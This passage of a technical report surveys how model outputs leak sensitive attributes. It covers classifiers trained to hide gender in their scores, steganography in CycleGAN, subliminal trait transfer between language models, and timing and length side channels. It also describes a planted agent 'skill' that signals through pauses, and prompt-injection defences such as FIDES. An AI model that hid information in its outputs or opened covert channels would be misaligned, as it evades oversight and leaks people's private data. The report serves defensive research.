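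Covering up the obvious parts of a photograph has the same weakness. In *Who Can See Through You?*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked three older vision-language models privacy questions about 522 photographs. The models answered 77% to 94% of the questions about the original pictures, and still answered 61% to 70% after software had masked or replaced the sensitive regions. These figures include wrong answers, so they don't measure how often the models inferred the private information correctly.

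Details that are harmless on their own can also identify someone when combined. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a photograph that shows a patient's wristband, a clinic room number and a distinctive treatment device. None of these identifies the patient alone, but together they may leave only a few candidates, and a clinic schedule could then supply the name. Tsaprazlis and colleagues therefore rate recipients by the outside information they have, their ability to draw inferences and their goals. A company that reviews its output fields one at a time will miss this risk.

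### Does deleting a field still reduce use?

Even after the deletion, a customer who holds the photograph can send it to one of these models instead of the original service. Defenders of the deletion can reply that it still makes the inference harder and withdraws the company's endorsement, and that it was never meant to make the inference impossible. They can add that many customers will not bother to look for a substitute.

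PRISM offers some evidence of how much time automation saves. Twenty computer science students tried the same task on a sample of the profiles, with help from search engines and language models. They needed 485.75 minutes, against 56.5 for the fastest model. They scored 100 for sex, which equalled the best model, but averaged 37 over all 12 attributes, against 47 to 54 for the models. People can usually judge sex from a photograph, so for this attribute the danger of automation is that it takes less time and effort, not that it reveals something people would miss. A restriction that makes the inference slower or harder therefore addresses the right problem. But deleting a field cannot make the inference harder than it is with the next best tool, and such tools now take less time and effort to use.

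The remaining obstacle is mostly the one-off effort of switching. A customer with millions of photographs can spread that effort over all of them, and Amazon sells a ready-made gender field. A small firm that would have used the field only because it was already in the results is more likely to give up. Removing the field also makes customers less likely to think of sorting people by gender, since they no longer see a value with that label in every answer. Wang and colleagues' findings lend this a little support, because people who do not realise what a model can infer are less likely to ask it to.

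None of this measures how much use falls. To measure that, we would need the number of customers who inferred gender before and after Microsoft's June 2023 deadline, including those who moved to another supplier. Microsoft's request counts could not provide this number, because a customer who switched to Amazon would look the same as one who stopped.

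## Hidden encoding in scores, images and text

An output can leak more about a forbidden attribute than the correct answer reveals through correlation. Researchers have deliberately trained classifiers to leak this extra information through their scores. They have also found image generators and language models whose outputs carry unintended hidden information.

### One score, two answers

*Honest-but-Curious Nets* (Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz, 2021) describes a company that supplies a classifier to answer one question about a photograph, such as whether the person is smiling. The user runs it on their own phone, or under encryption, and sends the company only the resulting scores. The company never sees the photograph or the network's internal numbers, but because it trained the classifier, it can build a code into the scores and keep the key for decoding them.

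The name comes from cryptography, where an honest-but-curious party follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn as much as possible from the messages it receives. As before, O is the output, C the correct answer and A the forbidden attribute. Malekzadeh and colleagues define

honesty = Pr[the label read from O equals C]

curiosity = Pr[the company's guess from O equals A].

Both are accuracies on new photographs. A curiosity figure means little without the base rate, the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

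A single number can encode the outputs of two classifiers. For example, the company could add 0.8 times the output of a smile classifier to 0.2 times the output of a gender classifier.

| Person | Score | Verdict at the usual cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, not smiling | 0 | Not smiling |
| Man, not smiling | 0.2 | Not smiling |
| Woman, smiling | 0.8 | Smiling |
| Man, smiling | 1 | Smiling |

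Every verdict about the smile is correct, and a score of 0.2 looks like an ordinary, fairly confident "no". Someone who knows the code can also read the person's gender from the score. If the four combinations of smile and gender are equally common, the score carries two bits of information, compared with one for the verdict.

Malekzadeh and colleagues then trained single networks to do both jobs on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The table shows results in per cent for smile detectors that return two raw scores, one for "smiling" and one for "not smiling". The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier trained only to detect the hidden attribute. An ordinary smile detector had an honesty of 92.15%.

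| Hidden attribute | Curiosity, ordinary detector | Honesty, encoding detector | Curiosity, encoding detector | Dedicated classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth open | 79.56 | 91.84 | 93.40 | 93.42 |
| Male | 68.20 | 92.36 | 97.21 | 97.67 |
| Heavy makeup | 60.96 | 92.12 | 88.63 | 88.89 |
| Wavy hair | 57.93 | 92.17 | 76.74 | 77.29 |

The company learned almost as much from the smile score as it would have from running a second classifier on the photograph. The accuracy of its gender guesses implies that the score carried at least 0.7 of a possible 0.9 bits of information about gender. The smile detector was no worse at detecting smiles. The company's guesses were least accurate for wavy hair, but wavy hair is hard to detect even for a network trained only for that.

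### What ordinary classifiers leak

The ordinary detector is the control in this experiment, and its scores revealed very little beyond correlation. About 67% of the training photographs show women, so the 68.20% accuracy for gender is close to the base rate. The 79.56% accuracy for an open mouth is close to what smiling alone predicts. People often open their mouths when they smile, and in the training data, guessing "open" for everyone who is smiling and "closed" for everyone else is right 77.5% of the time.

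A test on the UTKFace photographs showed the same for race. Malekzadeh and colleagues trained classifiers to tell men from women, then tried to infer from the scores whether each person was white. With an ordinary classifier, they did no better than chance. With one trained to encode race in its scores, they achieved an AUC of 0.89, while the AUC for gender fell only from 0.97 to 0.94.

Song and Shmatikov had recovered race from the internal layer of gender classifiers on the same collection. A network can therefore overlearn an attribute without leaking it through its score. Ordinary training does not optimize the output to carry this extra information, so releasing only the score does withhold much of what the network has inferred.

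That protection is less certain when the permitted question has more than two answers. Malekzadeh and colleagues guessed gender with 75.86% accuracy from the scores of an ordinary classifier for black, brown or blond hair, against a base rate of about 66%. Much of the gap is probably due to differences in hair colour between the men and women in the collection, but the researchers did not measure how much.

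### Raw scores, probabilities and labels

A service can return raw scores, probabilities or only a label. Converting raw scores to probabilities leaves less room to hide information, because adding the same amount to every raw score doesn't change the probabilities. For a yes/no question, this reduces the number of independent values from two to one.

This made little difference for the smile detector, whose probabilities still revealed gender with up to 96.02% accuracy, at an honesty of 91.60%. The loss was greater when the attribute had more values than the permitted answer. Malekzadeh and colleagues trained age classifiers to encode which of five racial groups a person belonged to.

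| Age groups in the answer | Ordinary classifier, raw scores | Encoding, raw scores | Encoding, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 44.7% | 72.5% | 53.8% |
| Three | 46.7% | 76.2% | 67.7% |

The figures are accuracies at guessing race. The encoding classifiers' accuracy on age stayed within about a percentage point of the ordinary classifiers'. When the output has too little room for both, encoding race makes the answers on age less accurate. With two age groups, a different training setting raised accuracy on race from 53.8% to 71.5%, but accuracy on age fell to 66%, compared with 83% for the ordinary classifier.

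Malekzadeh and colleagues did not test bare labels, but the error budget limits how much yes/no answers could leak. The smile detector that encoded gender is wrong for 7.6% of people. If it returned only "smiling" or "not smiling", those errors could raise the accuracy of a guess about gender from about 68% to at most 76%. With the raw scores, accuracy reached 97%. The error budget does not limit leakage through scores, because a score can vary on the correct side of the cut-off without causing an error. Replacing scores with labels would therefore remove most of this channel, but customers would lose the confidence measure that helps them combine answers from several services.

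### Who can read the code

The company can read the score because it trained a decoder alongside the classifier. The user may have full access to the network and still see nothing wrong. Scores from encoding classifiers tended to be less decisive than those from ordinary classifiers, but Malekzadeh and colleagues conclude that telling the two apart is not trivial. They suggest that regulators test services on photographs whose sensitive attributes are known, but such a test can detect the encoding only of attributes the regulator thought to label.

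A customer who trains a private copy of a classifier can copy its hidden encoding too, even without supplying or asking for labels of the encoded attribute. Malekzadeh and colleagues trained a "student" network, half the size of the original, to imitate a smile detector's probabilities on unlabeled photographs. The original's outputs revealed gender with 92.73% accuracy, and the student's with 91.62%.

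This leakage was deliberate. The training objective rewarded the network for making gender recoverable from the score, and without that reward almost no leakage appeared.

### A map that contains the photograph

An image generator can produce a hidden code even when nobody intends it to. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found this in CycleGAN, a system that learns to translate between two kinds of picture without matched pairs. They trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and another, G, turns a map y into a photograph.

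Two pressures shape the networks. Separate critic networks penalise maps and photographs that do not look genuine. A second penalty, the cycle-consistency loss, measures how far a picture changes when it goes through both networks and comes back:

‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖.

CycleGAN includes this loss to keep the translation faithful, so that a road in the photograph becomes a road in the map. But a street map does not record the colour of roofs or the position of every tree, so many different photographs fit the same map. If the map contained only its visible content, G could not rebuild the original photograph and the loss would stay high. F can lower the loss by adding the missing detail to the map in a form that the critic does not detect.

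The trained networks did this. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey on the map, yet G restored every dot. When Chu and colleagues increased the map's contrast, faint variation appeared in areas that had looked solid.

To find out where the information was, they added random noise to the maps and measured how much the rebuilt photographs changed. Noise of about three levels, out of the 256 that each colour value has in an ordinary image file, was too faint to see but did nearly the maximum damage. Smooth noise, which shifts neighbouring pixels together, did very little. G was therefore relying mainly on tiny differences between neighbouring pixels, and much less on the visible map. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail to make files smaller, also destroyed the reconstruction.

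Images have plenty of room for such a signal, which need not look like what it encodes. When Chu and colleagues edited a tree into a photograph, the map changed well beyond the spot where the tree stood. Adding the same change to an unrelated map did not reliably produce a tree.

G, the decoder, learned the code together with F. As training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make G produce a chosen photograph. Chu and colleagues describe this as cooperation, though both networks were trained only to lower the shared loss. They did not test whether a third network, trained on pairs of maps and photographs, could also learn to read the signal.

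### Removing the reward

In *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (2019), Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko found the same behaviour in two other image translators trained with a cycle-consistency loss. In one of their CycleGAN examples, the system turned a video game frame into a map of labelled regions and wrongly labelled a car as part building, part tree, but the return network still rebuilt the car perfectly.

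They then added faint random noise to each translated picture during training, before the return network received it. Hidden signals no longer survived, so hiding them no longer lowered the loss. In a task that turned pictures of one animated actor into another, training this way cut the system's sensitivity to noise from 6.5 to 1.1. It also improved the translations, lowering the average squared error from 32.5 to 22.2. The system had been hiding information instead of learning the task properly. Removing the reward for hiding information worked much better here than using a critic to detect fakes, since the original system already had such critics and they had missed the signal.

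The roofs and trees that CycleGAN hid were not forbidden information, but a designer can also hide a forbidden attribute in an image. *Subverting Privacy-Preserving GANs* (Liu, Tan and Garg, 2020) showed this with "sanitized" face pictures that passed standard privacy checks but still let the tool's designer recover every person's identity.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A language model can pick up a trait from text unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on the numbers alone. After training, the student said "owl" more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026)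 reports that the preference did not pass between different base models, for instance from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

The effect can be large. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 100,000 number sequences from a teacher model instructed to love cats. When asked what animal they loved, the students named a cat in 42% of answers, compared with 8% for the original model. A teacher instructed to hate cats produced almost the same result, 39%, so in this case the numbers mainly passed on the topic of cats rather than the teacher's attitude toward them.

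*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that animal preferences also passed through other kinds of text, in all eight new tasks it tested, though the strength of the effect varied widely. In a summarising task, a preference for whales passed almost every time, while one for giraffes did not pass at all.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the student's starting point, and a simplified calculation shows the idea. Let θ₀ be the weights that both models start from, and let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + Δ, where Δ includes whatever produces the trait. For small changes, a model's outputs on some set of texts shift by J times the change in its weights, where J is a matrix that depends on θ₀ and the texts. If the student learns by reducing its squared difference from the teacher's outputs, its first step is ηJᵀJΔ, where η is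 the step size. How far that step goes in the teacher's direction depends on

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any text, even lists of numbers, therefore cannot move the student away from the teacher's weights at first, and usually moves it closer. If the student starts from other weights, it has a different J and the guarantee disappears.

A small experiment shows the principle without any language. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a network that learns to recognise handwritten digits and has some extra outputs that nobody trains, which change only because they share layers with the rest. A student network with the same starting weights learns to copy only these extra outputs, on pictures of random noise. In a similar experiment, *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports that such students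 recognised digits with 55% accuracy on average, where guessing gives about 10%. The steps that improved the copying were almost unrelated to those that would have improved digit recognition, but the two agreed on 78% of steps, which was enough for the students to learn to recognise digits.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific account for language models. The instruction to love owls acts roughly like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal state. This shifts the teacher towards owls and, as a side effect, changes which numbers it writes. A student that learns to write numbers the same way ends up with a similar shift, and so also comes to prefer owls. The same shift has different side effects in another model. Applying the matching shift inside a second model, OLMo, made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers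 that Qwen had written.

### How strict is the condition?

Later experiments show that a shared base model makes transfer much stronger but is not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small models, using number sequences. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of the students favoured the teacher's animal more than any untreated control did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among them. When the two models had different starting weights and a different order of training data, only 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points among them.

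Part of the signal can be as simple as how often the teacher begins a sequence with each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only those frequencies, and this kept 40% to 92% of the effect in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another. A filter that checks the sequences one at a time would find nothing, because no single number means "owl".

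The effect can also weaken or disappear when the prompt or training method changes. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student model to favour wolves. It mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the question came with the same standing instructions as the training data, and in 12.9% without them, close to the original model's 8.9%. They found no effect when they retrained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, but Tang and colleagues did find one with full retraining in a much smaller model.

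A student model learns more from a teacher model when it sees the teacher's probabilities for each next word as well as the words themselves. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a random mathematical function, then trained students on unrelated text that the teacher generated. A student that saw the 32 most likely next words with their probabilities explained 38% of the variation in the function's outputs, while one that saw only the words explained none. This matches the result for classifiers, where a code could be hidden in the scores but mostly not in the labels.

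### From a model's traits to a person's

One of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments comes closer to forbidden attributes than the owl preference does, because it involves people's gender rather than only a model's own trait. They trained a teacher model to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. A student model then learned from the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French. The student answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names, so it had partly learned the teacher's rule for treating people differently by gender.

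A company that trains its model on another model's output could inherit such a rule without any reviewer seeing it in the data, which would break a ban on acting on gender. These experiments are much weaker evidence that a chatbot's ordinary replies secretly reveal each user's gender. The student models learned one fixed trait from tens of thousands of sequences, whereas someone trying to learn about one user may have only a few pages of text. A chatbot is more likely to leak information through the visible content of its replies, as when Llama wrote about Korean street food for a user who liked miso soup.

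### Three conditions for hidden encoding

Hidden encoding needs spare capacity in the output, a training reward that favours using it, and a decoder matched to the code.

| Case | Spare capacity | Training reward | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile detector that encodes gender | The exact score, beyond yes or no | Making both smile and gender recoverable | The company's, trained with the detector |
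| CycleGAN | Differences between pixels too faint to see | Rebuilding the photograph from the map | The return network, trained with the map-maker |
| Subliminal learning | The choice of numbers | Imitating the teacher | A student, usually from the same base model |

In subliminal learning, training rewards the student but not the teacher, so the teacher has no incentive to encode its preference for owls in the numbers it generates. The numbers depend on that preference only by accident, because of how the teacher's weights connect one thing to another. To rule out this kind of leak, someone therefore has to know both how a company trained the model that writes the text and what other developers do with the text.

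The decoder condition is the least reliable protection. A customer who has never met the designer cannot guess an arbitrary code, but can train a decoder given enough outputs and the matching attributes. Some traits also pass between unrelated models through ordinary prose. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) studied a method that uses a hidden instruction to select which examples of preferred and rejected answers go into a training set. The resulting traits transferred to different base models.

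Developers have the most control over the reward, provided they recognise it. Suppose a company wants short written descriptions of faces that never mention race, and trains the model partly on how well an image generator can redraw the face from the description. Skin colour would help the generator, so training would favour descriptions that convey it through other wording. This code could emerge without anyone asking for it, and a reviewer searching the descriptions for racial terms would find none.

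## Leaks through response time and length

An eavesdropper who cannot decrypt a language model's replies can still learn about their content, because the size and timing of the encrypted messages depend on what the model writes. This leak does not require a hidden code, and a code in the wording would only be useful to someone who could decrypt the reply.

### Why encryption leaves the length visible

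A language model first reads the whole prompt, which is quick because it can process all the words in parallel. It then writes the reply one token at a time, and each token takes about as long as the last. If reading takes t₀ and each token takes τ, a reply of n tokens takes about

T ≈ t₀ + nτ,

so anyone who can time the reply can estimate its length. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, checked this on four models that they ran themselves. The correlation between token count and time was at least 0.987, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. For GPT-4o over the internet it was only 0.370, probably because network delays and other customers' requests changed the speed.

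Some services also use speculative decoding, in which the system drafts several tokens with little computation and the main model checks them together. This produces predictable text faster, so the timing of a reply depends on its content as well as its length. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes an attack that identified users' queries from this timing pattern with over 90% accuracy.

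Encryption doesn't hide size either. It scrambles a message and adds a roughly constant number of bytes, so longer messages are still longer after encryption. Most chatbots stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready, so an eavesdropper can work out the length of each piece in order. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), an earlier attack of this kind reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%.

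### Guessing a language or a verdict

Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie first tried to infer which language a user was translating into, which can hint at nationality or ethnicity. Models split some languages into more tokens than others, and the same sentence takes more bytes in some languages. The attacker therefore computes output bytes per token and output bytes per input byte, and compares both ratios with profiles made from 1,000 translations into each language.

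After 50 requests from one user, the attacker identified the language with an average precision (the share of guesses that were right) of 82.5% on Tower, 77.2% on M2M100 and 80.5% on MBart50, all of which are translation models. After a single request, precision on Tower was only 48%. The attacker almost always recognised Chinese and Russian but sometimes confused Romance languages with one another. Using response times measured over a network instead of exact token counts barely changed the averages.

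Their second attack tried to infer a model's verdict from the length of its reply. The model sorts a text into one of two classes and then explains its choice. The attack works because explanations for one class tend to be longer than for the other. For example, when Gemma 2 judged whether two arguments took the same side, it wrote more if its answer was "not similar". Across 12 such tasks, the attacker was right 63% to 67% of the time with Gemma 2, compared with 50% for guessing.

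A developer can accidentally widen the gap in response length between two classes. Many prompts include a few worked examples, and models imitate their length. When the examples had longer explanations for the class that already got more words, the attacker's success rate with Gemma 2 rose to 79%. With similar examples, a remote attack on GPT-4o succeeded in 74.7% of trials using only timing and input length. The attacker regularly sent GPT-4o their own requests to correct for changes in its speed. If the two classes were "ill" and "healthy", an equally large gap would reveal a forbidden attribute.

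### Finding one topic in encrypted traffic

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether an eavesdropper can pick out conversations on a sensitive topic. The researchers sent 28 models 100 differently worded questions about the legality of money laundering, 100 times each, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the sizes of the encrypted messages and the time between them, then tested them on wordings left out of the training data.

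McDonald and Bar Or scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and recall is the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags. They report scores above 98% for 17 models, but their detailed results show only 13 models at 98% or higher and 17 above 97%. The lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite, and they say random guessing would score 50%.

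Most of the leak came from message sizes. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a score of 100%, while timing alone gave at most 64.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sends about 18 tokens at a time, was an exception, with 83.4% from timing and 78.5% from sizes.

Real users rarely ask about money laundering, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a background of 10,000 other conversations for each one on the topic. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% at 20% recall. They advise reading this conservatively, and the small number of background questions tested supports that caution. Their figures imply about 2,340 per trial, since one false alarm among that many would produce the 10.5% precision they report for several models at 50% recall. A precision of 100% therefore means no false alarms in about 2,340 questions. At 95% confidence, the true false alarm rate could still be as high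 as one in 780, or about 13 false alarms for every conversation on the topic. At that rate, if an eavesdropper caught a fifth of the on-topic conversations, less than 2% of the conversations flagged would be about money laundering.

The experiment tested only one topic, so it is also unclear what the classifiers learned to recognise. Most Quora questions have nothing to do with financial crime, so the classifiers may have detected the typical pattern of a legal answer. The experiment does not show whether they could tell money laundering from tax evasion, or recognise that someone is asking about an illness.

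### Telling diseases apart

*NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested finer distinctions. In its medical conversations, users asked a model which disease matched their symptoms, and the attacker had to identify which of ten diseases the conversation was about. A second set covered ten kinds of contract clause. The table shows the attacker's accuracy in per cent, where guessing gives about 10%. For the last column, the attacker used only the number of tokens that arrive together, which an eavesdropper can still estimate from timing when the sizes are hidden.

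| Service | Clause | Disease | Disease, sizes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | 92.9 | 98.2 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek's API | 88.7 | 93.7 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4o's API | 80.7 | 73.0 | 11.0 |
| Another developer's chatbot, built on GPT-4o | 89.2 | 92.0 | 11.2 |

Health is a forbidden attribute, so these results are much more relevant to this report than Whisper Leak's. However, the researchers built the prompts from structured data, and real patients' messages vary more.

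The chatbot built on GPT-4o leaked more than the API behind it. OpenAI's API sends about two tokens per message, but the chatbot's software split them up before passing them to the user. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found full protection in only one of seven common ways to deploy a language model, the chatbots that large vendors such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves.

They also reconstructed whole conversations and report success for 95% of them on average, counting a reconstruction as successful if it was at least 50% similar to the original. That threshold was easy to meet for the medical prompts, because the best matches in the attacker's own collection already had a similarity in meaning of 0.94 out of 1 before any reconstruction.

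OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced defences between August and October 2025, after McDonald and Bar Or had collected their data, so the scores for those companies' models do not reflect these defences. Other providers declined to act or did not reply.

The leak persists in models without such defences. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open models on their own server (*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, 2026). They used the traffic to identify which of six kinds of request a user had sent, such as coding or summarising. Their accuracy was 76.7%, compared with 17% for guessing. The exchanges used only 60 different prompts, so accuracy on new prompts could be lower.

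An eavesdropper can also infer a person's attributes from the AI agents they use. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) identifies which agent produced a stream of encrypted traffic, then matches agents to the sensitive attributes of their likely users. For example, a person who often consults an agent for diabetics probably has diabetes or cares for someone who does.

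### Who gains, and why deleting a field does not help

The eavesdropper gains most from these leaks. Encryption already keeps the eavesdropper from reading a gender or health field, so deleting the field does not by itself hide anything more. If a service infers a user's illness, deletes the "diagnosis" field, but writes advice that depends on the illness, the length of the advice can still reveal the illness. Deletion helps only if it also makes the length and timing of the reply independent of the attribute.

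Customers who can read a reply usually learn nothing more by timing it, but its length can reveal something the reply doesn't state. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told models to keep a one-digit number secret and then gave them ordinary requests from real chats. The models refused to state such secrets when asked directly. But a trained decoder using only the length of the replies guessed the digit correctly in 41.3% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 53.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 10% by chance. Removing every digit from the replies before measuring their length made almost no difference.

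Someone running a program on the same server as a model can observe the model without monitoring network traffic. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a program that runs on one graphics processor and estimates the length of replies that a language model writes on another. The program times its own operations, which slow down when the model uses the shared memory. Encrypting the connection to the user does not prevent this.

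### Accidental leaks and deliberate signals

All these leaks are side channels because they are unintentional. The length of GPT-4o's explanation can reveal its verdict to an eavesdropper, but GPT-4o does not lengthen the explanation for that purpose. A covert timing channel would need a sender that deliberately varies the delay, as Lampson's service did with its paging rate.

An AI agent could do this by writing more text, running a web search or starting a program that waits. In *SkillWatermark* (2026), an attacker writes a "skill", a set of instructions that an agent loads, to make the agent pause for chosen lengths of time. An accomplice who watches the encrypted traffic can then read a message from the pauses. The attacker designed the timing code and the agent followed it, so the experiment does not show a model deciding to signal through its timing, and neither do the attacks described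 above.

Random noise may be enough of a defence when a difference in length is accidental, but a deliberate sender can repeat a message until it gets through.

### Padding, batching and dummy messages

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was unusually hard to protect. The table gives the attacker's score in per cent.

| Defence | Before | After | Cost |
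|---|---|---|---|
| Padding: adding random text to each message | 97.5 | 92.9 | More data to send |
| Batching: sending five tokens at a time | 98.2 | 94.8 | Text appears in bursts |
| Injection: sending dummy messages at random intervals | 98.1 | 93.3 | Two to three times the traffic |

Batching helped most of the other models much more. McDonald and Bar Or believe padding probably removes the practical risk from current attacks even at 92.9%, but they did not measure this on real traffic.

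Padding hides size but not timing, so its value depends on how the model generates text. When Zhang, Wu and colleagues simulated padding, accuracy fell to about the levels in the last column of their table above, which are close to guessing for GPT-4o but still above 70% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's model predicts several tokens at once, and the number that arrive together depends on the text.

Dummy messages work only in large numbers. In a simulation with DeepSeek's API, adding one for every five real messages left the attacker's accuracy on contract clauses at 94%. Adding one for every real message cut it to 12% but doubled the number of messages.

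### Fixed lengths and fixed times

A more thorough approach is to make every reply equally long. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie tried the simplest version, asking the model for a 60-word explanation. The attacker's success rate fell from 88.2% to 61.9% with GPT-4o but rose slightly with Gemma 2, from 79.3% to 80.3%. An instruction to the model is in practice a training-based restriction, because it works only as well as the model has learned to follow it.

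Software outside the model can pad every reply to the same length and delay the faster ones. For translation, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie estimate that making every reply take as long as the slowest language requires would increase the Tower model's average response time by 93%, because Korean needs about twice as many tokens as other languages. The increase would be about 13% for the other two models. Padding the translations to equal length would also increase output by 67% for Tower and 108% for the other two.

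If every reply arrives after exactly the same delay, timing carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits, so it can't leak anything, accidentally or deliberately. A fixed delay adds little waiting for a service that answers only "yes" or "no", unless the model writes out its reasoning first. A chatbot would have to hold every reply for as long as its longest one could take, and could no longer stream. Allowing four delivery times would reduce the wait but let the timing of each reply carry up to two bits, when a binary attribute needs only one.

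Rounding message send times limits timing leaks less effectively than sending messages at a steady pace. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) found that rounding left about a fifth of a deliberate timing channel open, while steady pacing closed it.

A provider can avoid delaying everyone's replies if the attacker has to send requests. Many services save their work on the opening of a prompt and answer faster when another prompt starts the same way, so an attacker can test guesses about what someone else has typed. *Mirage* (2026) detects bursts of such guesses and delays only the replies to them. This defense does not work against a passive eavesdropper, who sends no requests for the provider to detect.

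## Restricting inputs, data flows and output types

Padding every reply keeps an eavesdropper from learning much, but the customer still reads whatever the model wrote. To limit what the customer learns, a company can withhold data from the model, control where data go after the model reads them, or fix the form of the answer. Code outside the model enforces these limits, so they hold however the model was trained, but their guarantees differ.

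### Taking data away before the model runs

Suppose a company crops each photograph X to a reduced version R and gives the model only R. The model produces the output O. If O depends on the person only through R, then

I(A;O) ≤ I(A;R) ≤ I(A;X).

This is the data processing inequality. It means that no output can reveal more about the attribute A than the input did. To prove it, one can add up what R and O together reveal about A in two ways:

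I(A;R) + I(A;O|R) = I(A;O) + I(A;R|O).

The model computes O only from R and perhaps some random numbers, so O adds no information about A once R is known, and I(A;O|R) is zero. I(A;R|O) cannot be negative, so I(A;O) is at most I(A;R). The same argument applies to the step from X to R.

The inequality holds for every possible model, even one whose designer colludes with the recipient, so nobody has to inspect the weights. It is most useful when R carries no information about the attribute, as with the identical transcripts of the 43 voices in the promotion experiment.

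The guarantee fails if information reaches the model by another route. A file name, a customer account or a memory of earlier chats can reveal a gender that the company has cropped out of the picture. The program that reduces the input can also reveal the attribute through its errors. For example, if a transcriber makes more mistakes with some accents than with others, the mistakes carry information about the accent. For a recipient with background knowledge K, the limit becomes I(A;R|K), which can be positive even when I(A;R) is zero, as in the example of the hint about glasses and gender.

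More often, the inequality holds but R still contains information about the attribute. Cropped and blurred x-rays, for example, still contain information about race. A transcript removes the pitch of a voice but keeps words like "my husband", which can hint at the speaker's gender. Suppose half the people in a set of photographs are women, and clothing alone correctly indicates gender for 90% of men and 90% of women. Blacking out the faces then leaves at least 0.53 bits of information about gender per picture, and the inequality allows the model to pass on all of it.

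A company usually can't calculate I(A;R) for a picture or a recording, and a failed probe does not show that it is zero. The company can calculate it if the reduced input has few possible values. For example, if the model receives three tick-box answers instead of a photograph, there are eight possible inputs, and the company can count how often each occurs among men and women.

The inequality also limits how useful the output can be. If C is the correct answer to the permitted question, then I(C;O) ≤ I(C;R). For example, cropping out the chin stops a model from using beards to infer gender, but also from reporting beards. Removing inputs therefore works best when the task does not need the sensitive data.

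### Following data through an agent

Some tasks do need sensitive data. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, which are programs that search a mailbox, read a database or send a message. A clinic's agent may have to read a patient's record to arrange an appointment. FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets the agent use such data and restricts where they can go next. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, designed it mainly against prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or web page. Its labels also protect confidential data. It works as follows:

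1. Each tool labels the data it returns. One part of the label lists who may read the data, and the other records whether they come from a trusted source. The permitted readers of an email, for example, are its sender and recipients.
2. Combined data take the stricter label. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a text based on both.
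3. The model's response takes the combined label of everything in the conversation, because FIDES does not trace which parts of the conversation influenced the response.
4. FIDES can keep an item out of the conversation by storing it as a variable. The model sees only a name, such as "#read_emails_0", and can pass that name to another tool without reading the content.
5. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. A tool may send a piece of text only if everyone who will receive it is allowed to read it. For actions with serious consequences, the policy can also require that the decision to act and the data used come from trusted sources.

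Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks in which attackers plant instructions for the agent. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, but none succeeded against that agent or FIDES when the checks were on. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o when nobody attacked it.

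| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
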